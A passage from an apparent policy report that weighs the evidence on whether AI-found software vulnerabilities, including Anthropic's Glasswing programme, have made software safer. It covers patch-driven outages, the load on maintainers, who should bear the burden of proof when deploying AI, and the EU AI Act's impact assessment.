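Other evidence on attacks is mixed. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the overall rate. But the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google finding that exploitations grew by almost 100 percent. VulnCheck reported a rise of only 10 percent, perhaps because the two companies count different things over different periods.

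### The backlog of unfixed flaws

By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible security flaws. Its public register listed 4,866 as reported to maintainers but not yet fixed, and only 217 as fixed, according to an analysis by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had found almost 12,000 more possible flaws since early September but marked only 15 more as fixed.

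These figures probably make the backlog look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares them with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows that maintainers have repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported to 680 projects. That is still only 12 percent. But the public figures leave out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. They also leave out the more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic says it has fixed in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral source.

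The flaws in a backlog existed before anyone reported them, so a backlog doesn't by itself make software less safe. The danger grows if attackers find the flaws sooner than they otherwise would have. Anthropic reports that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so for serious flaws it reports from January 2027, it will cut the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30. The company accepts that this may put more pressure on maintainers. Earlier publication warns users sooner, but it also tells attackers about any flaw that nobody has fixed.

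Whether AI has made things worse depends on what we compare the present with. Suppose attackers would exploit 10 flaws a year if nobody had AI, 30 if only attackers had it, and 15 if defenders had it too and fixed half of the flaws first. A critic of AI in general could reasonably compare 15 with 10 and conclude that AI has increased attacks by 50 percent. But someone deciding whether defenders should use AI has to compare 15 with 30, because attackers will have it either way, and would conclude that defenders' use of AI halves the attacks.

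### Outages, and who bears the cost

In November, a series of outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security repairs or other malfunctions. The US government said there was no sign that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

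The evidence that repairs caused an outage is strongest for the one at the NSA. The director of national intelligence attributed it to the repair of flaws in the programming language PHP, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Gil (2026), in *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things*, cites a report based on unnamed sources that the NSA and Wall Street executives told members of Congress that efforts to fix AI-found flaws had caused recent outages.

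More software patches could plausibly cause more outages. Microsoft fixed over 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). But patches caused outages before AI, and nobody has shown how many of the recent outages would have happened without it. We would also have to weigh the damage from outages against the damage from any attacks the patches prevented.

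The harms and benefits are unlikely to be spread evenly. A large company can pay people to check reports, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Checking them took time he could have spent on real problems. Other people are harmed too, such as travellers when an outage grounds their flights.

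According to KIberblick, curl's maintainers were receiving so many reports of low- and medium-severity flaws that they now accept them only in public. Other projects may respond by letting AI write the repairs, which could create new problems. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious flaws in a range of conditions. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. The sample is small and the researchers chose complex flaws, but the results suggest that faster repairs aren't necessarily better.

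The evidence also covers too short a period. About 30 percent of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count had been public for more than a year before the first known attack, so we can't yet know what attackers will do with the flaws recorded in 2026. VulnCheck also considers it too early to tell. By the time we know, defenders and attackers will have newer models, so the answer may already be out of date.

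Nobody has shown whether using AI to find flaws has made software more or less safe. The best evidence of harm concerns outages and maintainers' time. We don't know how much damage attacks would have done if the flaws AI found had not been repaired, or how many attackers learned of a flaw because a defender found it.

A trial could answer part of the question. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that apply. It could choose by lottery which applicants to scan first and compare them with those still waiting. If 2 percent of projects suffer an attack through a newly found flaw each year and scanning halves that, the trial would need about 2,300 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could still measure maintainers' workload and how quickly they fix serious flaws.

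### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this incomplete, the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. On the precautionary view, a deployer should have to show that a system is unlikely to backfire before using it widely. The deployer chose to take the risk, usually stands to gain from it, and holds most of the data. The people at risk may never learn that they were harmed and may find it hard to get the system withdrawn if they do.

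Participants in the workshop on unintended consequences said that most policy areas, unlike clinical medicine, have no system for collecting reports of harm. They also thought evaluators may need stronger proof to raise unwelcome findings than to report a success, and that the most vulnerable people have the least power to make harm known. If critics have to prove harm under these conditions, many backfires will continue because nobody has studied them.

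The permissive view is that critics should have to show a serious risk before anyone blocks a useful system. Many effects appear only in use, so a deployer can't rule them out beforehand, and no trial can prove that a harm is exactly zero. Delay also hurts people, such as a pupil who fails maths but would have passed if her school had bought an AI tutor, and these people are hard to identify.

Lehner and Yeo give the permissive side another argument, that organisations may already be too cautious. In their radiology example, using AI more than doubles the value of the hospital's decisions, from 0.18 to 0.40 on an arbitrary scale. Including the blame for mistakes the AI causes lowers the value to the hospital to 0.15, so the hospital would be better off without the AI even though it helps patients. This argument is convincing for visible mistakes such as missed cancers, but it doesn't apply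 to backfires that nobody notices, because deployers aren't blamed for them. Organisations could easily be too careless about these backfires while being too cautious about visible mistakes.

The district will extend the tutor only if its trial measures a gain of more than 2.4 points, so the vendor has to prove a benefit. If critics had to prove harm instead, the district would extend the tutor unless the trial measured a loss of more than 2.4 points.

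| True effect of the tutor | Chance of extending it if the vendor must prove a benefit | Chance of extending it if critics must prove harm |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of 1.5 points | Under 1% | About 76% |
| A gain of 2 points | About 38% | Almost 100% |

The precautionary rule would usually keep a helpful tutor from more pupils, and the permissive rule would usually give more pupils a harmful one.

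The burden of proof can change during a deployment. It seems reasonable to allow a small, reversible pilot if there is some evidence of benefit, a comparison group and a stopping rule, but to require a measured gain before a wide release. A system that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm should face a higher standard even at the pilot stage. Holding back a security tool may not be the cautious choice, though, because attackers may deploy theirs anyway.

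### What the EU's impact assessment requires

The European Union's AI Act puts part of the burden on deployers. Article 27, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires some of them to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It excludes AI for critical infrastructure. The deployer has to describe:

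- how it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

None of these items requires a counterfactual. A risk of harm implies some comparison with not using the system, but the deployer doesn't have to estimate what would happen without it or set up a comparison group. The assessment does help with two of the other tests, because it records a purpose and identifies the groups at risk. Deployers have to update it when any of these details change, but they don't have to retest whether the system works.

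A European school could complete the EU AI Act's assessment for an AI tutor without finding out whether the tutor lowers maths scores. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it evaluates what pupils have learned, including when it uses the results to steer their learning, so many tutors would probably qualify. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so schools would need to check the current text and dates.

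Defenders of the assessment can fairly say that it is meant to protect rights, not to test whether products work, and that a small school can't run a trial for every purchase. But with little extra work, a school could also write down in the assessment what it expects to happen to the intended outcome without the system, and how it will find out if it was wrong. A school that can't afford its own comparison group could find out by joining a trial with other schools.
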